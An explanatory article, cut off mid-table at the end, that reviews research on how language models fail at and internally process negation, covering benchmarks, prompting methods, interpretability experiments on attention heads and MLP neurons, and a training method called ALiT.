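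The negative bias that Song and colleagues measured, a tendency to say "no" too often, may also have helped ChatGPT here. ChatGPT wrongly said "no" to 24% of the original yes-or-no questions. Yet it answered 89% of the same questions correctly in its own words and 95% when given four options, so it had usually found the answer in the passage. Saying "no" often lowers the blindness score because a pair counts only if the model says "yes" to both versions. A model that ignored "not" and said "yes" to each version independently with a probability of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With a probability of 0.6 it would score 36%, even though it handled negation no better. Scoring the questions in pairs therefore reduces the problem of models not knowing the answer, but negative bias can still distort the results of yes-or-no tests.

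Larger models did better, with lower scores. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 37 points lower than the 8-billion one on multiple-choice questions, and also scored lower in the other formats. In the Qwen2.5 family, the score for free answers fell from 47.5% with 3 billion parameters to 38.2% with 72 billion, so even the largest model still repeated about two-fifths of its correct answers. These results agree with the later findings on model size by Vrabcová and colleagues.

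The models generally had higher blindness scores when the correct answer was a more popular entity, as measured by Wikipedia page views. LLaMA had the largest difference between the least and most popular quarters of the questions, at 31 points. Better knowledge of popular entities could raise the score without any change in how a model handles negation, but probably not by this much. If a model repeats 40% of the answers it gets right, an increase in accuracy from 80% to 100% adds only 8 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that models have stronger shortcuts for popular facts, which training texts mostly state in the affirmative, but they did not test this explanation.

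They also repeated the free-answer test with questions from another collection, Natural Questions. The four models scored between 36% and 46%, and the range was the same when the researchers chose the negation at random from a longer list of expressions. Some of these expressions are not full negations. For example, a correct answer to "Who hardly smokes the hookah in Alice in Wonderland?" would be someone who smokes it a little.

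### A larger test with newer models

Yoon and colleagues built a much larger set of pairs from six existing datasets. PopQA and RippleEdits ask about real-world facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning about invented people and places, and GQA and PTR ask about images. A program found the part of each question that asks for the answer and inserted one of four negations there. For example, it changed "What is the capital of India?" to "What is by no means the capital of India?" After removing faulty items, the researchers had 105,048 pairs and tested the models on about half of them.

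They applied three measures, each only to the cases that passed the one before:

1. Original accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Answer change is the share of those cases in which the model gives a different answer to the negated question.
3. Category preservation is the share of the changed answers that are of the right kind, such as a city when the question asks for a city.

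For GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, the three averages were 52.3%, 48.0% and 95.5%. At these rates, the model would answer about 523 of 1,000 original questions correctly. When those 523 questions were negated, it would repeat about 272 of its answers and change the other 251, and about 240 of the new answers would be of the right kind.

The table shows the percentage of the time each model repeated a correct answer. The overall figures weight every dataset equally, and the averages for text and images are calculated from the published results.

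| Model | Original accuracy | Repeated, all datasets | Repeated, text | Repeated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42 | 53 | 55 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 37 | 44 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47 | 47 | 51 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 71 | 71 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 54 | 54 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 52 | 58 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 40 | 45 | 29 |

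Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their overall figures exclude the two datasets on which most of the other models did best. A comparison on text alone is fairer. On text, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks behind OLMo, a much weaker model on the original questions, and Gemma 3 27B ranks slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. The larger Gemma models repeated fewer answers than the smaller ones.

The results also varied widely between datasets. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 39% of its correct answers on GQA, with questions such as "What is not the color of the clean shirt?", and 68% on SynthWorlds, with questions such as "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" SynthWorlds supplied 840 of the 105,048 pairs but counts as much in the averages as PopQA, which supplied 37,426.

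A changed answer can still be wrong, because the third measure is based only on the kind of answer. If a footballer later became a coach, "coach" would pass as a reply to "The occupation of this person is not ___", although it is false. The researchers removed questions with several right answers from PhantomWiki but do not say they did so for all the datasets. The repetition rates are therefore a lower limit on the share of wrong answers to the negated questions.

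GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers were the same, including when the answers were its own. On a sample of answers from Gemma 3 12B, it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 98% of cases, so using it to judge its own answers probably had little effect on the repetition rates.

For the six open models, Yoon and colleagues could also measure confidence, defined as the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. Models repeated that answer to the negated question more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this relationship differed between models. If a model used the right answer to decide what to exclude, greater confidence should have made the negated question easier.

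### The favoured fallback answer

When a model does change its answer, it often gives the same new answer to different questions. Yoon and colleagues grouped the questions by relation or type, such as questions about capitals, and took each model's most frequent answer to the negated versions in each group as its fallback answer.

A default answer such as "Paris" is correct for most negated questions about capitals, so a model can get them right without using anything it knows about the country. A high rate of changed answers can therefore overstate how well a model handles negation.

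The fallback does harm when it is also the original answer. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated their original answer more often in these cases than in the rest, for 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset. Gemma 3 12B repeated 66% of its correct answers when the original answer was also its fallback, and 47% when it was not.

The comparison is partly circular, because repeated answers help determine which answer counts as the fallback. Suppose many questions in a group have the original answer "football", and a model repeats it each time. "Football" could then become the model's most frequent answer under negation even if the model never gave it in place of another sport. Counting only cases where the model changed its answer would give a cleaner estimate of the preference. The team's analysis of the models' internal computations provides separate evidence that such preferences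 exist.

### Whether the questions make sense

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question because almost any answer is correct. A reader might take "not" for a mistake, perhaps for "now", and reply "Madrid". Models may sometimes repeat their answer to the original question for a similar reason, answering what the user probably meant to ask. They would still be failing to follow the literal wording, but not because they failed to process "not".

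Neither study shows how common this reading is among people, because neither asked people to answer the questions. Kim and colleagues had three people check their data for errors. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check whether each negated question was grammatical, had a single clear meaning and reversed the whole original question. The model rejected 17% of the items, mostly because "never" added a reference to time. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 items and unanimously judged 99% of them unambiguous.

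These checks deliberately did not test whether a question sounded natural. The judge was instructed not to fail a question "merely because it is unusual in ordinary conversation". A question can have one clear literal meaning and still be so odd that a listener assumes the speaker meant something else, so the checks do not rule out this explanation.

Some of Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation cannot account for every failure. In the yes-or-no format, the instructions stated what "{not X}" meant, so the models had little reason to treat the negation as a slip. They still answered "yes" to both versions of 31% to 50% of the questions. Multiple-choice questions such as "Which team did not win the first 'Super Bowl'?" are also fairly normal, at least in a quiz, but LLaMA and Mistral did worse on them than on free-answer questions.

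The researchers also gave LLaMA eight solved examples before each question. Compared with eight affirmative examples, eight negated ones lowered the blindness score by 10.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 8.5 points on multiple-choice questions, but raised it from 55.7% to 61.4% on fill-in-the-blank questions.

Other results fit better with the idea that models misread the intention behind the question. OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason before it answers, had a blindness score of 35.1% on free answers, only about 8 points better than ChatGPT. A version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 17.4% after extra training in reasoning. It seems unlikely that o1 was worse than such a small model at understanding the word "not", so the score must partly reflect how a model handles an odd question. The link with confidence fits both explanations, since a model that strongly favours "Madrid"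 might also be more likely to treat the "not" as a mistake. Giving the same questions to people, and telling both people and models that the negation is intentional, would help separate the two explanations.

### Reasoning and prompts

Time to reason makes a large difference in some cases. The small Qwen model had scored 46.9% before its extra training on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the original questions fell only slightly, from 88.8% to 86.0%, so a loss of knowledge explains very little of the improvement. The reasoning helped when the model was asked which player was not sent off in a football match. It first identified the player who was, then accounted for the "not" and chose someone else.

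Prompts that ask an ordinary model to reason helped less. Kim and colleagues tried three. One asked the model to think step by step, another to divide the question into smaller claims, and the third to criticise its first answer and then revise it. The table gives the average blindness score over the four formats, in percent:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Smaller claims | Criticism and revision |
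|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 34.8 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 40.1 | 44.2 | 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.8 | 29.0 | 35.2 | 34.7 |

The averages combine results that differ widely. Thinking step by step cut Claude's score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 53.4% to 25.8%, but raised ChatGPT's score on yes-or-no questions from 30.9% to 35.4%. In one example, ChatGPT had to complete a sentence about a Swedish actress who "didn't win" an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. In its reasoning, ChatGPT identified Ingrid Bergman as the winner and noted that the sentence described someone who did not win, but still gave Ingrid Bergman as the answer.

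A debate between ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude reduced the average to 24.5%. Each model gave an answer, the models argued about the three answers, and a moderator model chose the final one. A majority vote among the same three models scored 46.5%, worse than ChatGPT or Claude alone. Voting cannot help much when the models tend to make the same mistake, but in a debate, one model can point out the "not" to the others. A debate does take much more computation than a single answer.

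Yoon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering, so it is unclear how far the reported failure rates apply to the same models when allowed more reasoning. Neither study tested the strongest models now available, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

### Tests that do not ask for an arbitrary alternative

Other tests avoid the odd question. In *Thunder-NUBench*, So and colleagues give a model a sentence and ask it to pick the correct negation from four options. The correct option negates the whole sentence. The others negate only part of it, contradict it without using a negation, or paraphrase it. If the sentence is "She stayed inside because it was raining", the full negation is "She did not stay inside because it was raining", while "She stayed inside because it was not raining" negates only the reason.

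The team wrote the full and partial negations by hand because language models often produced a partial negation when asked for a full one. The test has 1,261 items, mostly long sentences from Wikipedia. The next table shows the percentage error rates of models given no solved examples. One prompt gave a short definition of negation, and the other explained step by step how to negate a sentence. Guessing would give an error rate of 75%.

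| Model | Short definition | Detailed steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 48.6 |

The commercial models did far better here than one would expect from the repetition rates of newer models in the study by Yoon and colleagues, but the tasks differ a great deal. Recognising a negated sentence does not require a model to recall a fact, reject it and produce something else. The detailed instructions more than halved the errors of GPT-4.1 mini but did not help Llama. The hints that Truong and colleagues gave InstructGPT helped on most tests and hurt on one, so whether such prompts help seems to depend on both the model and the task.

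Most of the remaining errors were partial negations, which accounted for 75% of GPT-4.1's mistakes and 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some of these items depend on rules of logic that people do not always follow in conversation. The full negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" means he failed to do at least one of the two. "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" is too specific and counts as wrong. People tested by So and colleagues did well on average, but some had difficulty with this distinction. A model's errors on this test are therefore not always failures to notice "not".

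Most tests of negation focus on "not" and a few similar words. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) studied 214 expressions, including phrases such as "no longer" and words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "uncomfortable" and "careless". They collected 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia and trained models to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. They then tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations.

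Before the extra training, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answered 60.5% of the CondaQA questions correctly when the passage used a single negative word, and 56.4% when it used a negative prefix or suffix. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 57.2% and 51.3%. The other two models showed almost no difference. CondaQA also scores questions in groups with slightly altered passages, and a model passes a group only if it answers every question in it correctly. Llama answered 58.9% of all the questions correctly but passed only 14.8% of the groups.

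Training on prefixes and suffixes raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0%, while training on single words or phrases raised it to about 65%. Most of this gain may have nothing to do with negation, because accuracy also rose to 63.9% when Tan and Blanco trained RoBERTa on a general task, judging whether one affirmative sentence follows another. The other three models got worse with this general training, which is better evidence that their gains came from learning about negation. But the gains were small for the Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter version improved by at most 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

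The advantage of prefixes and suffixes may also come partly from their variety, since the training examples included 167 of them but only 36 single words and 11 phrases. Tan and Blanco repeated the training with six expressions of each type and the same number of examples for each expression. Prefixes and suffixes still gave the best results on CondaQA, but their lead over phrases shrank to between 0.1 and 1.9 points. Their lead over single words remained at 3 points or more for three of the four models. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about whether current commercial models make more errors on "unable" than on "not able".

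Models that combine images and text also have trouble with negation. Yoon and colleagues cite *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud et al., 2025) as evidence that models based on CLIP struggle to distinguish negated descriptions. CLIP measures how well a caption matches an image, so this weakness could affect a search for a street with no cars. In Yoon and colleagues' own tests, most models repeated fewer answers about images than about text. The original answer may be easier to replace when a picture shows alternatives, such as other colours, as it often does. Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated 26% of its correct answers on GQA and 31% on PTR.

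## What happens inside a model that reads the word "not"

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the "not" may have had no effect on its calculations, or an effect too weak to change the answer. Researchers can investigate which happened by recording and altering the calculations of an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. Two teams did this for negation in 2026. Both found that the "not" affects models' calculations even when they answer wrongly, but the teams explain the wrong answers differently.

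### Layers, heads and interventions

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Each vector passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to calculate the logits for the next token.

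Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of many attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head gives each token up to the current one a weight and copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token's vector at a time and consists of units called neurons. If e is the vector at the start and aᵢ and mᵢ are what attention and the MLP add in layer i, the final vector is

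h = e + Σ (aᵢ + mᵢ).

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) showed how attention and MLPs can carry out different steps of a task. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention copied information about the country, artist or actor to the final token. The MLPs then raised the logits of all three answers, including any already listed. In the last few layers, both attention and the MLPs lowered the logits of the answers already listed.

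Findings like these rely on the logit lens. Because every part adds to the same total, researchers can convert a single part's output into logits to see which words it favours. This does not prove that the model's answer depends on that part, so they also use interventions. In activation patching, they save a part's output from one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to the negated question about Spain. If inserting an output from the original question changes the answer back to "Madrid", the output it replaced helped to carry the effect of "not". Researchers can also disable a part and see what changes.

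### Sensitive to negation but still wrong

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, put 162 questions into four templates each, making 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair they chose two possible answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and counted the model as right if the correct one had the higher logit. Random guessing would score 50%.

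Six open models of about 7 billion parameters each, tested in versions not yet trained to follow instructions, were right on 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones.

To find out whether "not" had any effect, Zhou and colleagues compared the gap between the two logits in the two prompts. Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | "Dog" minus "frog" |
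|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The negation makes "frog" much less dominant. It goes from being about 148 times as likely as "dog" (e⁵) to 2.7 times as likely (e¹), but it is still the model's answer. If D is the logit of the negated prompt's correct answer minus that of the other answer, sensitivity is the share of pairs for which

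D(negated prompt) > D(positive prompt).

The invented pair counts towards sensitivity because −1 is greater than −5. The six models scored between 95% and 98% on this measure.

Sensitivity is a weak test because any increase in D counts, however small. The word "indeed" may also strengthen "frog" in the positive prompt, so the difference may not be due to "not" alone. Zhou and colleagues did rule out chance as an explanation for the average shift by repeating the calculation 500 times with randomly chosen words as the two answers.

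Using a single pair of answers made the models look slightly worse than they were. When the team averaged the logits of several correct and several incorrect answers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 4 to 8 points, to between 53% and 64%, still far below the accuracy on positive prompts.

A score near 50% could mean that a model was guessing, or that the familiar word determined its answer on about half the questions. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of its training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. Learning that "frog" goes with "amphibian" before learning to handle "not" would produce such a drop, but guessing would not. Zhang and colleagues found a similar fall and rise when they compared models of different sizes.

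### Late attention heads that favour the familiar word

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the later layers were bringing back the familiar association. To test this, they disabled the heads at the final token by letting them attend only to that token and to the first token of the prompt, a start marker with no content. These two tokens already received 64–80% of the attention on average, so the change should disrupt the model less than removing the heads altogether. The team disabled all the heads from a given layer to the end of the model and tried each layer as the starting point. The table gives the accuracy on negated prompts in percent:

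| Model | All heads active | Late heads disabled | Gain in points | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17.3 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 7.8 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 8.5 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 16.4 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 14.7 | 21 of 32 |

The gains are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the gain. Some layer will usually do better than the full model by luck. A score based on 648 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, or closer to 4 if the four versions of each question behave alike. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain gains of 15 to 21 points, but it could account for a good part of the gains in the two Qwen models.

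Zhou and colleagues report that the intervention left accuracy on positive prompts close to its normal level, though they show this in a graph without giving numbers. They also report that the layers after the best starting point contributed only to accuracy on positive prompts, so disabling those layers must reduce it somewhat. They did not test whether the altered models could still write normal text.

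Disabling the late heads reduced errors by a net 38% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen2.5. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so these heads can explain only part of the problem.

Other heads help with negation. When Zhou and colleagues disabled a few of Llama's layers at a time, accuracy fell sharply for layers around 14, rose for layers around 17 and hardly changed for much later layers. So the helpful and harmful heads are only a few layers apart.

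An earlier attempt to find the heads responsible for negation is harder to interpret. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to layers 4 to 6 of the smallest GPT-2 model. The paper's score is the log-probability of a word after an affirmative sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one, and the paper treats a negative score as good. But "fly" should be more likely after "Birds can" than after "Birds cannot", which gives a positive score. Disabling the heads also raised the score on the paper's own sentences but lowered it slightly on a second dataset. The heads appear to affect negated sentences, but it is unclear whether they help or hinder the model in handling them.

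### Building "not Y" or suppressing "Y"

A model could complete "An X that is not Y is" correctly in at least two ways, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression and construction. Under suppression, the model first favours all words that fit X, then makes those that fit Y less likely. For "A state of matter that is not a gas", it would first favour "solid", "liquid" and "gas", then make "gas" less likely. Under construction, it would combine "not" and "gas" into a new representation, such as "solid or liquid", which directly favours the right words.

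Earlier research on models made suppression seem more likely. For example, Yan and Jia found that models avoid repeating answers in a list by suppressing the ones already given.

Either method requires the model to connect "not" with the word it negates. In Llama and Mistral, Zhou and colleagues could tell almost perfectly whether a prompt was negated from the layer 4 vector at the last token of Y. This shows that information about "not" has reached "gas", but not that the model has computed what "not gas" means. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar delay with true and false statements. In early layers, the models' vectors mainly reflected whether a statement was negated. They didn't reflect whether it was true, regardless of negation, until the middle layers.

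Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, also found that models handle the negation word more easily than its scope, the words that the negation applies to. They gave GPT-J and Qwen3 4B ten solved examples of a task and extracted a vector that summarised it. They then inserted this vector into the model as it processed a new sentence without examples. They tested only cases that the models had solved when given the examples. When the task was to identify the negation word, GPT-J succeeded in about 90% of cases with the best vectors, and Qwen3 in about 80%. When the task was to identify the scope, success ranged from 0% to 50%. However, the scope task often required longer answers, which may explain part of the difference.

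To test whether models handle negation by construction or suppression, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to what attention added at the final token in layers 10 to 18. They listed the ten words whose scores each layer raised most and had another language model judge whether any were related to "not Y". It found at least one such word for more than 80% of the prompts. For example, "not gas" produced "solid", and "not located near the ocean" produced "inland". Among the words whose scores the layers lowered most, the judge found some related to Y for just over 30% of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

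The two percentages are not directly comparable. Each prompt had up to 90 chances to produce a match, with ten words at each of nine layers. "Not in Asia" also covers far more words than "in Asia", so accidental matches are more likely for construction. The judge's standards were fairly loose, since its instructions included an example that accepted "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues don't report how often such matches occur by chance, which they could have estimated by looking for the same words in the positive prompts.

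They also searched for construction in Llama's MLPs. Using a method that splits an MLP's output into simpler components, they inspected about 50 components for each of 20 prompts. Thirteen components, from 8 of the prompts, favoured words that fitted the negated phrase. One, for example, favoured "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source. This shows that construction can happen, but 13 out of roughly 1,000 components is too few to show that Llama usually handles negation this way.

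### A common direction for negation

Yoon and colleagues looked inside models as they answered questions like the one about Spain's capital, where the prompt does not contain the word to avoid. They studied four models trained to follow instructions: two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. At first they looked only at cases where the model had switched to another answer of the right kind, such as from "Madrid" to "Paris".

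They measured each intervention by how far it moved the model back towards its original answer. Let g be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original one. The shift is then

(g after "not" − g after the intervention) / (g after "not" − g for the original question).

If g is −5 for the original question and 2 for the negated one, an intervention that lowers g for the negated question to 0.6 has a shift of 1.4/7, or 20%. A shift of 100% would return g to −5, cancelling the effect of the negation.

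In Gemma 3 12B, "not" affected the final token of the prompt mostly indirectly, through words such as "the capital of". Blocking the path from "not" to those words in layers 8 to 11 caused a shift of 15.1%, and blocking the path from those words to the final token in layers 22 to 25 caused a shift of 21.9%. The direct path from "not" to the final token accounted for only 1.3%.

Negation changed the vector at the final token in much the same way whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the vector for each original question from the vector for its negated version. In layer 22, these differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the researchers subtracted this mean difference from the vectors for negated questions, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

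The result was much weaker in some of the other models. This table shows how often each model gave its original answer to the negated question, in percent, when the team removed the common direction at one fixed layer:

| Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1 | 11.6 |

The fixed layer was not the best for every model. A later experiment on factual questions used an earlier layer for Llama and Qwen and kept the intervention active while the models wrote their answers. Llama then gave its original answer in 21.3% of cases and Qwen in 11.1%, compared with 56.6% for Gemma 3 12B. A single direction therefore accounts for much of the effect of "not" in Gemma, but there is little evidence of this in Llama.

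Yoon and colleagues then found three kinds of change in the parts of Gemma 3 12B that respond to this signal. Some attention heads gave less weight to "Spain", which made the model less likely to retrieve "Madrid". Others gave more weight to "the capital of" and made city names in general more likely. Certain MLP neurons made particular cities more likely, often the same ones whatever the original answer. These neurons help explain the models' fallback answers.

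The team took the five heads that changed most and reset them to their values for the original question. This produced a shift of 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. Resetting 256 neurons produced a shift of 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. When the team reset both the heads and the neurons, the model returned to its original answer in 56.3% of cases.

The neurons lower the probability of the original answer as well as promoting a fallback. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation caused in these neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the new answer fell by 1.06. The new answer gained on the original mainly because the original fell so much.

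Yoon and colleagues say this differs from how people are thought to understand negation. A person might recall that Madrid is the capital and then rule it out. The models seem to weaken the retrieval of "Madrid" and fall back on a favoured city, without checking whether that city is the answer to exclude. This would explain why models repeat the excluded answer more often when it is also their fallback.

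### Why confident answers survive

Yoon and colleagues attribute the link between confidence and repeated answers to the size of the correction that "not" produces. Suppose "not" always reduces the lead of "Madrid" over "Paris" by 4 units of log-probability. If "Madrid" starts with a lead of 3, the model changes its answer, but if it starts with a lead of 6, "Madrid" still wins by 2.

The correction was also weaker when the model failed. In Gemma 3 12B, one important head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer.

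Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the correction in 606 cases where the model had repeated a correct answer. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons changed the model's answer in 41.4% of them. Removing what five attention heads copied from words such as "Spain" changed it in only 5.1%, and doing both changed it in 42.4%. The correction is therefore often present but too weak, though more than half of the answers stayed the same even with both interventions.

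If confident answers persist because the model retrieves them more strongly, the heads that retrieve them should support them more in failed cases. Yoon and colleagues found no such increase in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker. These results contradict that part of the explanation, and the source of the extra confidence is still unknown.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) compared successes and failures that started from similar levels of confidence. Rana had Qwen2.5 7B complete 2,500 sentences with one word each, under an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'". The model broke the rule in 5% of its answers when it would have given the forbidden word less than 20% of the time without the instruction, and in 44% when it would have given the word at least 80% of the time.

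Confidence was not the only cause of failure. Among the prompts in the top group, the forbidden word had a probability of about 0.93 without the instruction, whether or not the model obeyed. With the instruction, the probability fell to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures. Some of this difference follows from the definition of a failure, since a model is unlikely to give a word with a low probability. But the difference still shows that the same instruction can work well for one confident answer and hardly at all for another. In the last layer, the MLP promoted the forbidden word more strongly in the failures, and attention suppressed it less.

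### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the change that "not" already causes in a model's logits, then trains the model to produce the exaggerated version. The target logits for the first token of the answer are

target = original + β × (negated − original),

where β is at least 1. The method chooses the smallest β that puts some other answer ahead of the original one by a required margin. This margin is the lead that the top answer had on the original question, so a more confident answer needs a larger correction.

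Take a model with these invented logits:

| Answer | Original question | Negated question | Change | Target with β = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 10 | 8 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Paris | 4 | 7 | +3 | 11.2 |

"Madrid" leads by 6 on the original question and by 1 after "not" is added. With β = 2.4, "Paris" leads by 6. If "Madrid" had started with a score of 7 and changed by the same amount, the required margin would be 3 and β would be 1.2. The training also penalises changes to the model's answers to the original questions.

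The team trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, one of their six datasets, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a specific alternative answer. Unlikelihood training only lowers the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original. The table gives the results in percent on the other five datasets, except for the last column, which is an average over four general tests:

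| Method | Changed answers | Of the right kind | Variety of answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.4 |

The variety score is the percentage of answers in a group that differ from the most common one. ALiT changed slightly fewer answers than the other methods but had the best overall balance. Supervised fine-tuning made the model rely heavily on a few stock answers, while DPO and unlikelihood training often produced answers of the wrong kind. On new questions from PopQA, ALiT raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6%. It slightly reduced variety and lowered general ability by 0.4 points. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed.

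It is less clear whether ALiT reduces the harm done by fallback answers. Yoon and colleagues report that the trained model changed 40.2% of its answers when the original answer was also the fallback and 67.1% when it was not. These figures and the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6% cannot all be correct for the same test, because an overall rate cannot be higher than the rates for both groups.

The results also do not show whether the model learned what "not" means or learned to avoid its usual answer whenever it sees the word. Yoon and colleagues did not test questions that contain "not" but keep the usual answer, such as "Which city is not only Spain's capital but also its largest city?", where the correct answer is still Madrid.

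### Comparing the two explanations

Both teams found that negation lowers the model's score for the original answer and raises its scores for alternatives, and that much of this happens in the middle layers. Yoon and colleagues present their study as a more detailed account of the processes that Zhou and colleagues described. They disagree about what raises the alternatives and why the model fails. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model builds a meaning for "not Y", which separate heads then override. According to Yoon and colleagues, the model turns to a favoured answer, and the correction is too weak.

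Both explanations of failure could apply to the same model. Heads that favour the familiar word would increase its lead, and a weak correction would then be less likely to overcome it.

Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement about alternatives. "Not a gas" has a clear meaning for a state of matter, because only a few other states exist. "Not the capital of Spain" fits almost every city in the world, so a model has little specific meaning to construct, and a fallback is convenient. The prompts also differ in whether they contain the word to avoid. An attention head can attend to "gas" and lower its score, as the heads in Yan and Jia's experiment did with earlier answers. When the prompt mentions only Spain, there is no "Madrid" to attend to, so reducing attention to "Spain" may be the nearest equivalent.

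Research on instructions to avoid a word also suggests that the role of attention depends on the prompt. In Rana's experiment, attention in the last layers made the forbidden word less likely, whereas Zhou and colleagues found attention heads in late layers that made the wrong answer more likely. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) disabled heads one at a time after instructions such as "do not mention X". About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely. The strongest heads of both kinds were in the middle layers.

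In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found that a forbidden concept could still be detected in Llama 3.1 8B's vectors when the model avoided mentioning it. This was true even when the prompt described the concept without naming it. They note, however, that an instruction to avoid a concept is different from a negated statement.

The choice of models may matter too. Zhou and colleagues drew their conclusions about construction from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that had not been trained to follow instructions. Yoon and colleagues found their strongest evidence in a version of Gemma 3 that had. Both teams analysed only one model in detail, Llama 3.1 8B, though in different versions, and removing the common direction had the least effect on that model. Neither team looked inside a model with more than 12 billion parameters.

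The methods could also make the same process look different. Zhou and colleagues counted "America" as evidence that the model had constructed "not in Asia". But if the model also favoured "America" after "not in Africa" and "not in Europe", "America" would be a fallback answer. Distinguishing a fallback answer from a constructed meaning would require prompts that keep the category fixed and change only what they exclude.

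For example, researchers could compare "A state of matter that is not a gas is a" with versions that exclude solids and liquids, and with a neutral prompt, "A state of matter is a". Each explanation predicts a different change in the logits relative to the neutral prompt:

| Process | Excluded state | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Little change | Both rise, whichever state the prompt excludes |
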